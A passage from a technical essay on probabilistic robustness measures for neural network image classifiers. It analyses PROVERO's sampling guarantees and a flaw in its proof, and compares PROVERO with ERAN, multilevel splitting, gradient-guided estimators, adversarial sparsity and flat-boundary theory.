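For θ = η = 0.001, with the logarithm in base 2, n is about 13, so each test can have a failure probability of at most 0.00077 instead of 0.01. Because the sample size grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, this lower limit requires only 56% more samples per test.

### An example far from the threshold

Baluta and colleagues illustrate the reduction in samples with θ = 0.1, η = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and a true density of 0.3. The baseline would again need over 55 million samples, while they say PROVERO needs 4,246. Applying the printed algorithm step by step gives a somewhat different count, but still far below the baseline's.

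| Test | Interval | Samples | Ends the run if | Expected hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proving | 0 to 0.1 | 152 | there are no hits | 46 |
| First refuting | 0.101 to 1 | 37 | there are at least 14 hits | 11 |
| Second proving | 0.05 to 0.1 | 2,110 | there are at most 154 hits | 633 |
| Second refuting | 0.101 to 0.5505 | 96 | there are at least 25 hits | 29 |

The proving tests have no realistic chance of returning "Yes" here. The first refuting test ends the run about one time in five. If it doesn't, the second usually does, after a total of 2,395 samples. If neither does, the third pair of tests almost certainly ends the run, after a total of 12,963 samples.

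PROVERO uses most of these samples on proving tests that were bound to fail. It can't identify those tests in advance, but a version that kept the results of the 189 samples from the first two tests could justifiably skip the second proving test.

### Why a clean image is expensive

An image with no adversarial perturbations should be the easiest case, and it is in the README's example run, where θ = 0.1 and η = 0.01. PROVERO draws 144 perturbations, finds no hits and returns "Yes" in about half a second. The first proving interval starts at zero, so its cut-off is zero hits. The test therefore works like the simple rule with 4,603 samples, but with a different threshold.

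PROVERO cannot use the shortcut at θ = η = 0.001, the settings that Baluta and colleagues used to compare hardness with attacks. The first proving interval, from 0 to 0.001, is exactly as wide as η, so PROVERO skips it. It can then return "Yes" only in the final test, after ten refuting tests have failed to return "No". The printed algorithm uses 177,452 samples to reach that "Yes", 99,828 of them in the final test.

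A single call to TESTER on the same gap would have given the full guarantee with 64,142 samples. The halving search therefore saves samples on images with densities far above the threshold, but nearly triples the number needed for every "Yes".

Asking for more precision would actually reduce the number of samples needed for clean images. With η = 0.0005, the first proving interval is wider than η, so PROVERO runs the test on it, and an image without hits passes after 14,622 samples.

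These counts assume that the logarithm is base 2 and that each sample size is rounded up, and there is good evidence that the tool does both. Under these assumptions, a complete run takes 20,753 samples at θ = η = 0.01 and 83,121 at θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001. Baluta and colleagues report exactly the first number for the PixelDP model and exactly the second as the median for the MNIST networks.

### A gap in the proof

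The proof of PROVERO's guarantee contains an error. The first Chernoff bound above, which limits the probability of wrong "No" answers, holds only if the deviation d is no larger than the mean μ. The paper states it for any deviation between 0 and 1, and the early refuting tests use it far outside its valid range.

At θ = η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the first refuting test separates 0.002 from 1. The formula gives N = 16.01, so the tool draws 17 samples, and the cut-off is 0.0538. The cut-off exceeds the mean of 0.002 by d ≈ 0.052, or 26 times the mean. A version of the bound that is valid for such large deviations, exp(−N·d/3), only limits the error to 75%, which is too weak to be useful.

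The actual error is easy to calculate. One hit in 17 is a share of 0.059, which is above the cut-off, so a single hit makes PROVERO return "No". If the density is exactly 0.001, the chance of at least one hit is

1 − 0.999¹⁷ = 1.7%

That is already more than the 1% error the guarantee allows for the whole run, and the later refuting tests raise the total to about 2%. With 16 samples instead of 17, the first test alone would still be wrong 1.6% of the time. Baluta and colleagues do not report these error rates, but they can be calculated from the printed algorithm.

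The faulty proof has a limited effect. A "Yes" is still as reliable as guaranteed, because the rate of wrong "Yes" answers depends on the second bound, which is valid here. The false "No" rate falls as the density falls, and is below 1% again at a density of 0.0005. The guarantee still holds at two other settings in the paper. The total error rate is about 0.5% at θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, and far lower at θ = η = 0.01. The guarantee fails at the settings used for the comparison with attacks, where an occasional false "No" would make an image look less robust than it is. This adds a little noise to the hardness values but isn't a reason to dismiss them.

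No correction seems to have appeared. The paper came out at the software engineering conference ICSE in May 2021 and still states the bound without the condition. Neither the README nor the project page, *Scalable Quantitative Verification for Deep Neural Nets*, mentions a problem.

Using exact binomial probabilities instead of the Chernoff bound would fix this. For each refuting test, the program would calculate the chance of k or more hits at density θ and choose the smallest k that keeps this chance below δ/n. At the settings above, the first test would require two hits instead of one and the third would require three instead of two, while the others could stay as they are. The total false "No" rate would drop to between 0.1% and 0.2%.

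Exact calculation also reduces the number of samples needed. A single binomial test with about 32,000 samples can separate a density of 0.001 from 0.002 with at most a 1% chance of error on either side. This is less than a fifth of the samples PROVERO uses for a "Yes". The single test would not stop early on images with a high density, but an initial test with a few hundred samples could make that possible.

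### From one radius to hardness

Each run covers one image at one radius. To find ε_Hard, Baluta and colleagues repeat the run at different radii, though they do not specify how many radii they tried or in what order. They conclude that the result is close to the true hardness with 99% probability, but a guarantee for each run does not automatically apply to the whole series.

Suppose the analyst starts at a small radius, moves outwards and stops at the first "No". The search can seriously overstate the hardness only if it passes the first tested radius at which the density is above 0.002. That requires a wrong "Yes" at that radius, which has a probability of at most 1% however many radii came before it. The 99% figure therefore applies to overstatement in an outward search.

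The risk of understatement, by contrast, grows with the number of radii, because a false "No" at any earlier radius ends the search. If the density stayed just below 0.001 over ten radii, and each run had the 2% error calculated above, the search would stop too early about 18% of the time. In practice the risk should be smaller, since the density at the smallest radii is often close to zero. An analyst who wants 99% confidence in all the answers together can divide δ by the number of radii. For ten radii, this increases the number of samples by about a third. The guarantee also requires the tests to be exact.

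A binary search over radii needs fewer runs, but relies on the density rising steadily with the radius. It also tests several radii beyond the true hardness, and a wrong "Yes" at any of them moves the search to radii that are too large, so the union bound has to cover both kinds of error.

Even if every answer is correct, the guarantee applies to density, not distance. If the density around an image climbs from 0.001 at a radius of 0.10 to 0.002 at 0.16, the guarantee allows either answer at any radius in between, so the reported hardness could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.16. In practice, the final test's cut-off means that PROVERO tends to switch from "Yes" to "No" at a density of around 0.00146, so at these settings it measures something closer to hardness at θ = 0.0015 than at θ = 0.001. This shift is the same for every image and network, so it matters little for comparisons, but anyone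 reproducing the numbers with another estimator would need to allow for it. The spacing of the radii also limits precision.

Measuring hardness also takes more computation than running an attack. Ten "Yes" answers at 177,452 samples each require almost 1.8 million runs of the network for one image. Thirty PGD attacks of 100 steps each would require 3,000 gradient calculations, each of which takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. The advantage of measuring hardness is that it doesn't depend on gradients or the network's internals.

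### Running times and scale

Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on 38 networks. Thirty-three were MNIST classifiers with about 3,000 to 88,500 hidden units. They chose these classifiers because the developers of the verifier ERAN had reported results on them. The other five were the ImageNet networks VGG16, VGG19, ResNet50, Inception-v3 and DenseNet121. For each network, they started with 100 images and kept those it classified correctly.

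The paper tests the MNIST images at 11 L∞ radii from 0.01 to 0.25 and the ImageNet images at four L2 radii from 2/255 to 14/255. It reports 36,971 "test images", but this must be the number of image-radius pairs, because the MNIST share, 35,431, is exactly 11 times 3,221, and the remaining 1,540 is four times 385. The ImageNet results are therefore based on about 77 images per network.

| | MNIST | ImageNet |
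|---|---|---|
| Networks | 33 | 5 |
| Time limit per image | 600 seconds | 2,000 seconds |
| Settings with reported sample counts | θ = 0.0001, η = 0.001 | θ = η = 0.001 |
| Average samples | 80,424 | 644,737 to 664,397 (three networks) |
| Reported time | 29.78 seconds per image | 0.003 seconds per sample |

All runs used Tesla V100 GPUs and finished within the time limits. Processing the images in batches made sampling about three times faster.

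The ImageNet averages exceed 177,452 samples, the length of a complete run at those settings. They probably add up each image's samples across all four radii, which would come to at most 709,808. If so, one "Yes" on a large network takes about nine minutes, and all four radii take a little over half an hour.

The paper reports that PROVERO needs 687 times fewer samples than the baseline on MNIST at the settings in the table, 27 times fewer at θ = η = 0.01, and 74 times fewer on ImageNet. If the ImageNet averages do cover four radii, the ImageNet figure understates the reduction, because it compares four runs of PROVERO with one run of the baseline. But the baseline is weak. On MNIST, a single call to TESTER would have needed 18,996 samples, less than a quarter of PROVERO's average. Nearly all of the improvement comes from using θ to set the sample size, and on these images the search for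 early answers mostly increased the number of samples.

PROVERO returned neither "Yes" nor "No" for fewer than 5% of the MNIST cases and fewer than 2% of the ImageNet cases. The algorithm printed in the paper cannot produce this outcome, because its final test uses a single cut-off and every possible count falls on one side or the other. The tool evidently differs from the paper here, although its sample counts match the paper's.

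### The comparison with ERAN

ERAN is used to prove that no adversarial example exists within a given radius. At each layer of the network, it computes a simple geometric shape that contains every value the inputs within that radius can produce. If the final shape lies entirely on the correct side of the decision boundary, the proof is complete. But the shapes also contain values that none of these inputs can produce, and this excess tends to grow with the radius. If the final shape crosses the boundary, the result is inconclusive, because the part that crosses may contain only values that these inputs cannot produce.

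Baluta and colleagues used DeepZono, the most scalable of ERAN's four analyses. They also tried DeepPoly, which ran out of memory on their machine. At L∞ radii above 0.05 on MNIST, DeepZono was inconclusive for more than half of the inputs. PROVERO finished in all of these cases and returned "Yes" or "No" in over 95% of them. ERAN's developers added support for the ImageNet networks' file formats at the request of Baluta and colleagues, and the timeouts mentioned in Section 1 occurred after that.

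PROVERO succeeded where ERAN did not because it checks a weaker property. At the settings used for this comparison, a "Yes" from PROVERO allows up to 11 in 10,000 perturbations to be adversarial, while a proof from ERAN allows none. The cases that ERAN left unresolved are therefore still unresolved for ε_min, unless PROVERO happened to find an adversarial example. Baluta and colleagues reasonably present the two tools as complementary, but the comparison doesn't show that sampling can replace verification.

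They also confirmed that PROVERO returned "Yes" wherever ERAN had found a proof. But PROVERO has to return "Yes" whenever ERAN's proof is correct, because there are then no adversarial perturbations to sample. The agreement suggests that neither program has a serious bug, but it doesn't show how accurate PROVERO is near its threshold.

The results support quite different statements about an image.

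| Result at radius ε | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Proof from ERAN | There is no adversarial example within ε |
| Inconclusive result from ERAN | Nothing |
| 4,603 random perturbations without a hit | The density is below 0.001, with 99% confidence |
| "Yes" from PROVERO at θ = η = 0.001 | The density is at most 0.002, with 99% confidence |
| "No" from PROVERO at θ = η = 0.001 | There is an adversarial example within ε, and the density is above 0.001 with about 98% confidence |

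The last row implies that, for a deterministic network, every radius at which PROVERO returns "No" is an upper bound on ε_min, just like the radius of a successful attack. PROVERO cannot return "No" without at least one hit, and that hit is an adversarial example. The search for hardness therefore also works as an attack that guesses at random, although it will usually give a much looser bound than PGD.

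NPAQ, an earlier tool by some of the same researchers as PROVERO, also measures how often a property fails. It translates a network into a logical formula and counts the inputs that violate the property. It handles only binarized networks (those whose weights and activations take two values) with up to about 50,000 parameters. It could not run on any of the 38 networks.

Later work combines the two approaches. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) uses random samples to estimate the range of values inside the network, then computes bounds on its output from these narrower ranges. The resulting bounds are tighter, take almost no extra computation to obtain, and reduce the computation needed for verification. But a sample can miss extreme values, so a proof that relies on the estimated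 ranges holds only with some probability. The result is still closer to ERAN's than to PROVERO's, because it is a claim about all the permitted perturbations and not just most of them.

### Checking a network that uses randomness

Because PixelDP adds noise inside the network, the same image can receive different labels on different runs. Verifiers like ERAN work only on deterministic networks, but PROVERO also works on PixelDP because its Chernoff bounds hold for independent trials even if they are not identically distributed. The density then measures how often the label is wrong over both the random perturbations and the network's own noise. The guarantee would fail only if the network carried information over from one query to the next.

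Baluta and colleagues set θ, η and δ all to 0.01 for the PixelDP test described in Section 2. PROVERO returned "Yes" at the L2 radii PixelDP had certified, and also at larger radii between 0.1 and 0.25.

Each run took 20,753 samples, and PixelDP averaged 25 noise draws for every prediction, so each run required more than half a million noisy evaluations. Runs took about 1,500 seconds per image on average, within the 3,600-second limit. A single call to TESTER would have needed only 6,415 samples.

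The check could have exposed a mistake in PixelDP's certificates, since a "No" inside a certified radius would be strong evidence that the certificate was wrong. A "Yes" is much weaker evidence that the certificate is right. If one perturbation in 10,000 were adversarial, the certificate would be false, but PROVERO would almost certainly return "Yes" because the density would be a hundredth of the threshold. Lowering θ to 0.0001 would make the check more sensitive, but with η reduced in proportion, the final test would need at least a hundred times as many samples, which would take well over a day per image at the same speed.

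## Measuring adversarial examples too rare for plain sampling

At a threshold of θ = 0.001, PROVERO returns "Yes" both for an image with an adversarial density of one in ten thousand and for an image with a density of one in a trillion. Telling them apart requires a smaller threshold, and the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the threshold.

### The cost of one in a billion

If one in a billion perturbations of an image is adversarial, an analyst would have to sample 4.6 billion of them for a 99% chance of finding at least one, and one is too few for a good estimate of the density. With N samples and a small density p of adversarial examples, the relative standard error is about 1/√(Np), so reducing it to 10% takes 100 billion samples. At 0.003 seconds per sample, the speed Baluta and colleagues reported for ImageNet networks, 4.6 billion samples would take 160 days and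 100 billion would take nine and a half years.

θ therefore determines which adversarial examples can affect hardness. In *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023) used a more efficient method, described below, to estimate the density of adversarial examples around an MNIST image at about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ for an L∞ radius of 0.15 and 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ for a radius of 0.18. With θ = 0.001, PROVERO would almost certainly return "Yes" at both radii.

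Both estimates appear to come from the same image. If so, making θ 600 million times smaller would reduce the image's hardness only from 0.18 to 0.15. When density climbs this steeply, a lenient threshold distorts hardness less than one might expect. But an isolated pocket of adversarial examples close to the image doesn't affect hardness until θ is smaller than the pocket's share of the perturbations. Hardness then drops to roughly the pocket's distance from the image.

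Rarity is mainly a problem when measuring individual images. Tit and colleagues note that plain sampling is good enough for estimating a network's average failure rate, because the least robust inputs dominate the average. But an average doesn't show which inputs are more robust than others. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) describes a CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD examples that, for nearly every input, was either almost always right or almost always wrong under random noise. A network trained on random noise had many inputs in between. Plain sampling at a single radius could sort the PGD-trained network's inputs into two groups, but it could hardly rank those within each group.

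### Multilevel splitting

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, tackled this problem two years before PROVERO. Their measure, statistical robustness, is the probability that a random input violates some property:

I = Pr[ s(X) ≥ 0 ], with X drawn from a chosen distribution

For a classifier, s is the highest logit among the wrong labels minus the logit of the original label. It is negative when the network predicts the original label and zero at the decision boundary. If X is a uniform perturbation of one image, I is the same as the adversarial density, as Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) point out in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the same measure and calls it probabilistic vulnerability.

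Plain sampling records only whether the label changed, so it treats a perturbation that nearly reaches the boundary like one that has no effect. Multilevel splitting, a method from a 1951 paper on particle transmission, uses the value of s as well. It sets a series of levels L₁ < L₂ < … < 0 and breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones:

Pr[s ≥ 0] = Pr[s ≥ L₁] × Pr[s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁] × … × Pr[s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_K₋₁]

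Webb and colleagues use an adaptive version, which chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw N random perturbations and compute s for each.
2. Set the level so that the top 10% are at or above it, or set it to zero if the top 10% have already crossed the boundary.
3. Discard the perturbations below the level and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Move every perturbation M times by a small random step, and undo any step that leaves the permitted region or falls below the level.
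5. Repeat from step 2 with the new perturbations until the level reaches zero.

The moves in step 4 form a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each position depends only on the one before. Without them, the sample would soon consist of copies of a few perturbations. With enough moves, the copies spread out over the whole region above the level, so they can be used in place of fresh random draws from it. The program adjusts the length of the moves so that it accepts roughly 23% of them.

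Suppose N is 1,000 and the correct label of an unperturbed image leads by 8, so s starts at −8. A run might go as follows.

| Round | Level | Perturbations at or above the level | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.1 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −3.4 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 3 | −2.0 | 100 | 0.001 |
| 4 | −0.9 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0 | 400 | 0.00004 |

The estimated density is 0.1⁴ × 0.4, or 4 in 100,000. A plain sample of 1,000 perturbations would have a 4% chance of containing at least one adversarial example.

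Estimating a density of one in a billion takes nine rounds. With N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, the values Webb and colleagues used in their first experiment, that comes to about 90 million runs of the network. If the samples in each round were independent, the relative standard error would be about 9%, and plain sampling would need over 100 billion runs to match that error.

If an image has no adversarial perturbations, the level never reaches zero. The analyst therefore chooses a minimum probability, P_min, and the program stops and returns zero once the running estimate falls below P_min.

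### How well splitting works

Webb and colleagues first tested the estimator on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties have at least one input that violates them and that the other 328 have none. Splitting found a violation for each of the 172, while plain sampling missed eight of the rarest, even with 10 billion samples. Both methods correctly returned zero for the other 328. A typical splitting run took 3 seconds and a plain sampling run took 3 minutes. The two methods' estimates agreed closely when violations were common enough for plain sampling to measure.

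They also agreed on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at radii where plain sampling was feasible, and on a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters. CIFAR-10 images, which have about four times as many input values as MNIST digits, needed more moves per round for the same accuracy.

In another experiment, Webb and colleagues tracked the robustness of an MNIST network during training with a provable defence against perturbations of L∞ radius 0.1. The network was already mostly robust at that radius beforehand. Training made it more robust at 0.2, but at 0.3 its robustness started to decline after about 20 epochs. They could not have detected these changes with the defence's own certificates, because computing them at 0.2 or 0.3 required more memory than the GPU had.

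P_min was e⁻²⁵⁰ in this experiment, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Plain sampling could not measure probabilities nearly that small, but this limit is still far too high to detect the pocket of one in 10¹⁰²⁰ from Section 2. Splitting could also miss much larger pockets, because it relies on s rising gradually towards the boundary, as it usually does. If s rises only at the very edge of a pocket, the survivors of the early rounds will probably be somewhere else, and the later rounds may never enter the pocket.

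Baluta and colleagues claim a guaranteed error rate for PROVERO, which the splitting estimator lacks. That guarantee relies on independent samples, but splitting copies the surviving samples, and a finite number of moves never makes the copies fully independent. The estimate is unbiased only if every round samples its region perfectly. A positive estimate proves that adversarial examples exist, because the run has found some, but an estimate of zero may mean only that the chains got stuck.

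Webb and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure is open to the weakest-point objection from Section 2.

### Two samples instead of ten thousand

In 2021, Tit and colleagues proposed a variant that needs less computation and has a stated error rate. In each round, their program removes only the perturbation with the lowest score s, replaces it with a copy of another one, and moves the copy t times without letting its score fall below that of the removed perturbation. An image passes if the lowest score has not reached the boundary after a fixed number of removals.

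With two perturbations, each removal multiplies the probability of the remaining region by about 0.61 on average. After 64 removals, this probability is typically around 10⁻¹⁴ and has a 99% chance of being below 10⁻¹⁰, so 64 removals limit the chance of passing an image with a density above 10⁻¹⁰ to 1%. A threshold θ of 10⁻³⁰ takes 167 removals. The number of network runs grows with the logarithm of 1/θ, whereas PROVERO's grows with 1/θ. At 40 moves per removal, the 10⁻¹⁰ test needs about 2,600 runs, while plain sampling would need to test 46 billion perturbations without finding an adversarial example.

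However, the 1% error rate holds exactly only with infinitely many moves per removal. Tit and colleagues compared their method with ERAN on 225 cases from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, using a probability threshold of 10⁻⁵⁰. Their method passed all 107 cases that ERAN had proved safe, but also 9 of the 112 that ERAN had rejected. They concluded that the violations in those nine were rarer than the threshold. Ten repetitions gave the same decisions, which is consistent with this explanation but also with chains getting stuck in the same way every time.

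On ImageNet, the test used a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵, with the number of moves set to 20. ResNet50 passed on 81 of 100 images at an L∞ radius of 0.02 and on 59 at 0.06. At the smaller radius, the test took about 1,500 runs of the network per image. PROVERO needs over a hundred times as many runs to return "Yes" at a threshold of 10⁻³.

### Letting gradients guide the sampling

Random moves are inefficient because most lead away from the boundary. Tit and colleagues (2023) used Langevin and Hamiltonian moves, which combine a random push with the gradient of s so that perturbations drift towards the boundary. An accept–reject rule corrects for this drift.

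Gradients are of little use with hard levels, so the method weights each perturbation. An adversarial perturbation has weight 1, and a harmless one, for which s is negative, has weight e^(βs). At β = 0 all the weights are equal. As the program raises β in stages, the weights of the harmless perturbations shrink towards zero. Multiplying together the average change in weight from each stage gives the density of adversarial perturbations.

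For the MNIST image at radius 0.15, ten gradient-guided moves per stage were enough to reach the reference value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. Webb and colleagues' estimator needed at least 500 random moves per round and gave lower densities with fewer. For a ResNet18 network and an ImageNet image, the reference density was 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ at an L∞ radius of 0.01, but splitting returned zero even with many samples and moves.

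These errors make a network look more robust than it is. They also cast doubt on the pass rates in the 2021 paper, which relied on 20 to 40 random moves per removal. Mu and Lim (2025) likewise warn in *Get Global Guarantees* that approximate probabilistic methods may miss adversarial examples and overestimate robustness. They present their own estimator as a statistically rigorous alternative.

The reference values come from long runs of the gradient-guided method, so they are not independent evidence of its accuracy. A linear model with a known failure probability of 10⁻¹² provides better evidence. On that model, the gradient-guided methods had clearly smaller errors than the methods that used random moves. Their guarantees are still only asymptotic.

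*Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses attacks to direct the sampling towards vulnerable regions. Importance sampling then corrects for the change of distribution. If a hit is a million times as likely under the new distribution as under the original one, it counts as a millionth of a hit. Tit and Furon acknowledge that the method depends on how effective the attack is and cannot handle inputs as large as ImageNet images. Webb and colleagues had avoided importance sampling because it works poorly in high dimensions.

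Whether such estimates are independent of attacks depends on how long the sampling runs. The definition of density does not involve an attack, and an endless run would give the same value with or without gradients. A short run, though, may fail for the same reasons as an attack. If a defence masks the gradient, the guided moves become ordinary random ones, which tend to give densities that are too low. If an attack misses a region, importance sampling based on that attack will probably miss it too. Such an estimate would therefore agree with PGD partly because the two methods share these weaknesses.

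Splitting with random moves uses no gradients, but it still follows s towards the boundary, much as some gradient-free attacks do. It also needs the network's scores, while PROVERO needs only the network's labels. Plain sampling is therefore the cleanest way to test whether density agrees with attacks, even though it can't detect rare adversarial examples.

### Adversarial sparsity

Olivier and Raj's *How many perturbations break this model?* still uses an attack but restricts its search to a randomly placed part of the permitted region. If the attack succeeds even when this part is small, adversarial perturbations must be plentiful. Adversarial sparsity is the average size this part must reach to contain an adversarial perturbation, so a higher value means a more robust network.

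In L2, they pick a random direction u and consider only perturbations of length exactly ε:

sparsity(x, ε) = average over u of the smallest angle α such that an adversarial perturbation lies within α of u

In L∞, they start from a random corner of the permitted region, where every pixel value has moved up or down by ε. They put the pixel values in random order and count how many, in that order, the attack must be free to change.

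The sparsity estimate uses 100 random directions or corners for each image, with a binary search on each. Every step of the search runs a version of PGD that pulls the perturbation back into the permitted part of the perturbation set after each update. If the attack succeeds, the next step tries a smaller part, and if it fails, a larger one. The estimate therefore depends on the strength of the attack.

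An undefended ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had an L2 sparsity at ε = 0.5 of 0.180, or about 10 degrees if the unit is radians. Its L∞ sparsity at ε = 8/255 was 56.8, so PGD, starting from a random corner, needed to control only about 57 of the 3,072 pixel values. Networks trained on adversarial examples all scored above 0.5 in L2 and above 200 in L∞.

Among these robust networks, however, sparsity did not rise with robust accuracy.

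| Network | Norm | Accuracy under attack | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, with extra training data | L2 | 80.5% | 0.590 |
| WideResNet-70-16, without extra data | L2 | 80.4% | 0.545 |
| WideResNet-34 | L∞ | 57.5% | 227 |
| ResNet-18, a newer training method | L∞ | 57.5% | 209 |
| ResNet-18, standard PGD training | L∞ | 47.2% | 277 |

The two L2 networks are almost equally accurate under attack, but on the images where PGD succeeds, adversarial perturbations are rarer for the network trained with extra data. The last row is harder to interpret because Olivier and Raj average sparsity only over the images for which an attack succeeds. Suppose a network fails on three images with sparsities of 100, 200 and 400, an average of 233. If better training prevents any attack from succeeding on the third image, the average falls to 150 even though the network has improved. Olivier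 and Raj suggest that this effect explains the pattern, which could be tested by comparing networks on the same images.

Sparsity is more informative for networks whose robust accuracy is zero, because it can detect improvements that robust accuracy misses. JPEG compression, a defence that strong attacks had already broken, raised L∞ sparsity from 56.8 to 80.9 but not L2 sparsity. Olivier and Raj conclude that it removes some L∞ perturbations and that its apparent benefit in L2 probably comes from obscured gradients. RICAP, a way of augmenting ordinary training data, raised L∞ sparsity to 105.

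Sparsity tracks the number of adversarial perturbations only if they are scattered fairly evenly. In that case, an L∞ sparsity of 56.8 would correspond to very roughly one adversarial corner in 10¹⁷. But suppose that every perturbation that brightens one particular pixel value is adversarial, and no others are. Then half of the random corners are already adversarial and need no changes. From the other half, the attack succeeds only when it reaches that pixel value, on average 1,536 places into the random order. The sparsity is then about 768, almost three times as high as for any network in the table, although a single random guess would fool the network half the time. Olivier and Raj give a similar example.

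### When the noise distribution is unknown

Density, statistical robustness and hardness all require the analyst to choose a noise distribution. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, instead look for the distribution that is worst for the network:

NPPR(x) = the lowest value of Pr[ f(x + δ) = y ] over all distributions of δ in an allowed set

Here y is the correct label, and no distribution in the set may produce perturbations larger than ε. The result can't be higher than the probabilistic robustness under any single distribution in the set, or lower than worst-case robustness. If the set contains every such distribution, the result equals worst-case robustness, because a distribution can put all its probability on one adversarial perturbation. How to interpret the measure therefore depends on which distributions the set excludes.

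Wang and colleagues use mixtures of a few Gaussian distributions to generate noise at low resolution, which they enlarge smoothly to the size of the image. They adjust the mixture by gradient descent to reduce the correct label's lead. They then draw noise from the adjusted mixture and count how often the network is still right on test images that it originally classified correctly. For a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10, the percentages were as follows.

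| L∞ radius | Uniform noise | Learned noise, same distribution for all images | Learned noise, depends on the label | Learned noise, depends on the image | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 99.71 | 97.51 | 95.57 | 98.67 | 34.91 |
| 8/255 | 99.30 | 91.10 | 86.51 | 95.01 | 6.33 |
| 16/255 | 97.26 | 73.25 | 64.88 | 84.17 | 0.05 |

At a perturbation size of 16/255, uniform noise fools the network on fewer than 3% of draws, but noise from a learned distribution fools it on up to 35%. Testing with uniform noise can therefore badly understate the risk from other kinds of random noise, even when no attacker tailors each perturbation.

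The estimate by Wang and colleagues can be far too high, although they describe it as conservative. Image-dependent noise should be at least as damaging as noise with a single distribution for all images, because the search could choose the same distribution for every image, and Wang and colleagues prove a result to this effect. Yet in the table the network scored 84.17% against image-dependent noise and 73.25% against noise with a single distribution, so the optimisation evidently stopped well short of the worst distribution. Their convergence theorem doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the search settles where the gradient is small. Like robust accuracy under PGD, the estimate is an upper bound that a better search could lower.

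## Why density and distance can move together, and when they do not

Baluta and colleagues called the agreement between hardness and attack results surprising, and the two can disagree because of the pockets described in Section 2. But if the decision boundary near an input is flat, the distance to it determines the density at every radius, so the two measures must agree.

### One flat boundary

Suppose an input has d pixel values, a flat boundary lies at L2 distance r from it, and the network mislabels everything beyond that boundary. Then ε_min equals r. A random perturbation changes the label only if it moves the input by more than r in the one direction that points straight at the boundary.

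As Section 2 noted, almost every perturbation from a high-dimensional ball has close to the full length ε. The squared length divides about evenly among d perpendicular directions, so the typical movement in any one of them is only ε/√d. This movement closely follows a normal distribution, which gives

density(x, ε) ≈ Φ(−r√d / ε)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Since Φ(−3.09) = 0.001, the density reaches θ = 0.001 when r√d/ε = 3.09, so

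ε_Hard ≈ r√d / 3.09

An MNIST image has 784 values, and √784 is 28, so its hardness is about 9r. If the nearest adversarial example is at distance r = 0.10, the hardness is 0.91. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so its hardness is about 126r.

If every input to a network had a single flat boundary nearby, hardness would be a fixed multiple of ε_min and the two would correlate perfectly. Changing θ would change the multiple but not the ranking. On MNIST, the multiple would be about 12 for θ = 0.01 and 4.7 for θ = 10⁻⁹.

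Hardness depends on the network's outputs at nine times the distance to the nearest adversarial example on MNIST, and at 126 times that distance for the larger image. The argument therefore holds only if the boundary stays flat far beyond the region that an attack explores.

The choice of radii matters for the same reason. The ImageNet runs in Section 3 stopped at an L2 radius of 14/255, or about 0.055. With a flat boundary, the density at that radius would exceed 0.001 only if an adversarial example lay within about 0.0004 of the image.

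### The L∞ version

For L∞ perturbations, the relation between density and distance also depends on the gradient. Let w be the gradient of the difference between the correct label's score and its nearest competitor's, with one component per pixel value. Near a flat boundary, we can treat w as constant.

An attacker moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction, which reduces the lead by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in w. A random perturbation moves each pixel by a uniform amount between −ε and ε, so most of the effects cancel out. The resulting change in the lead has a standard deviation of ε‖w‖₂/√3, where ‖w‖₂ is the L2 norm of w. If the nearest adversarial example is at L∞ distance r∞, then

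density(x, ε) ≈ Φ(−√3 · r∞ · ‖w‖₁ / (ε‖w‖₂))

and at θ = 0.001

ε_Hard ≈ 0.56 · r∞ · ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂

The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ reaches its maximum of √d when every pixel has equal influence. For a gradient in a random direction, the ratio is about 0.8√d, so the hardness of an MNIST image would be 12.5 times r∞.

At the other extreme, the network's output depends on only one pixel. The normal approximation fails here, but the density is easy to compute exactly. Half of all perturbations move that pixel toward the decision boundary, so the density reaches 0.001 almost as soon as ε exceeds r∞. Hardness and ε_min are then practically equal. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derived the same dependence on the gradient's norms and pointed out this special case.

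Hardness can therefore rank images wrongly in L∞ even when the boundaries are perfectly flat. Suppose image A has an ε_min of 0.02 and a gradient spread equally over 400 pixels, while image B has an ε_min of 0.03 and a gradient spread equally over 100. The norm ratios are 20 and 10, so A has a hardness of 0.22 and B has 0.17, even though B is harder to attack. In L2, flat boundaries cannot cause this reversal.

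### Measurements that fit a flat boundary

In 2015, Fawzi and colleagues proved that linear classifiers tolerate random noise about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial change. For 784 dimensions and an error rate of 0.001, their bounds give a ratio between 7.2 and 13.3, consistent with the 9.1 derived above.

They also measured the ratio on support vector machines that distinguish handwritten 4s from 5s. They scaled the images to unit length, searched for the smallest adversarial change to each, and used 500 random perturbations to find the radius at which 1% of them changed the label. At that error rate, the flat-boundary formula predicts a ratio of 12.0.

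| Classifier | Average adversarial distance | Average noise radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
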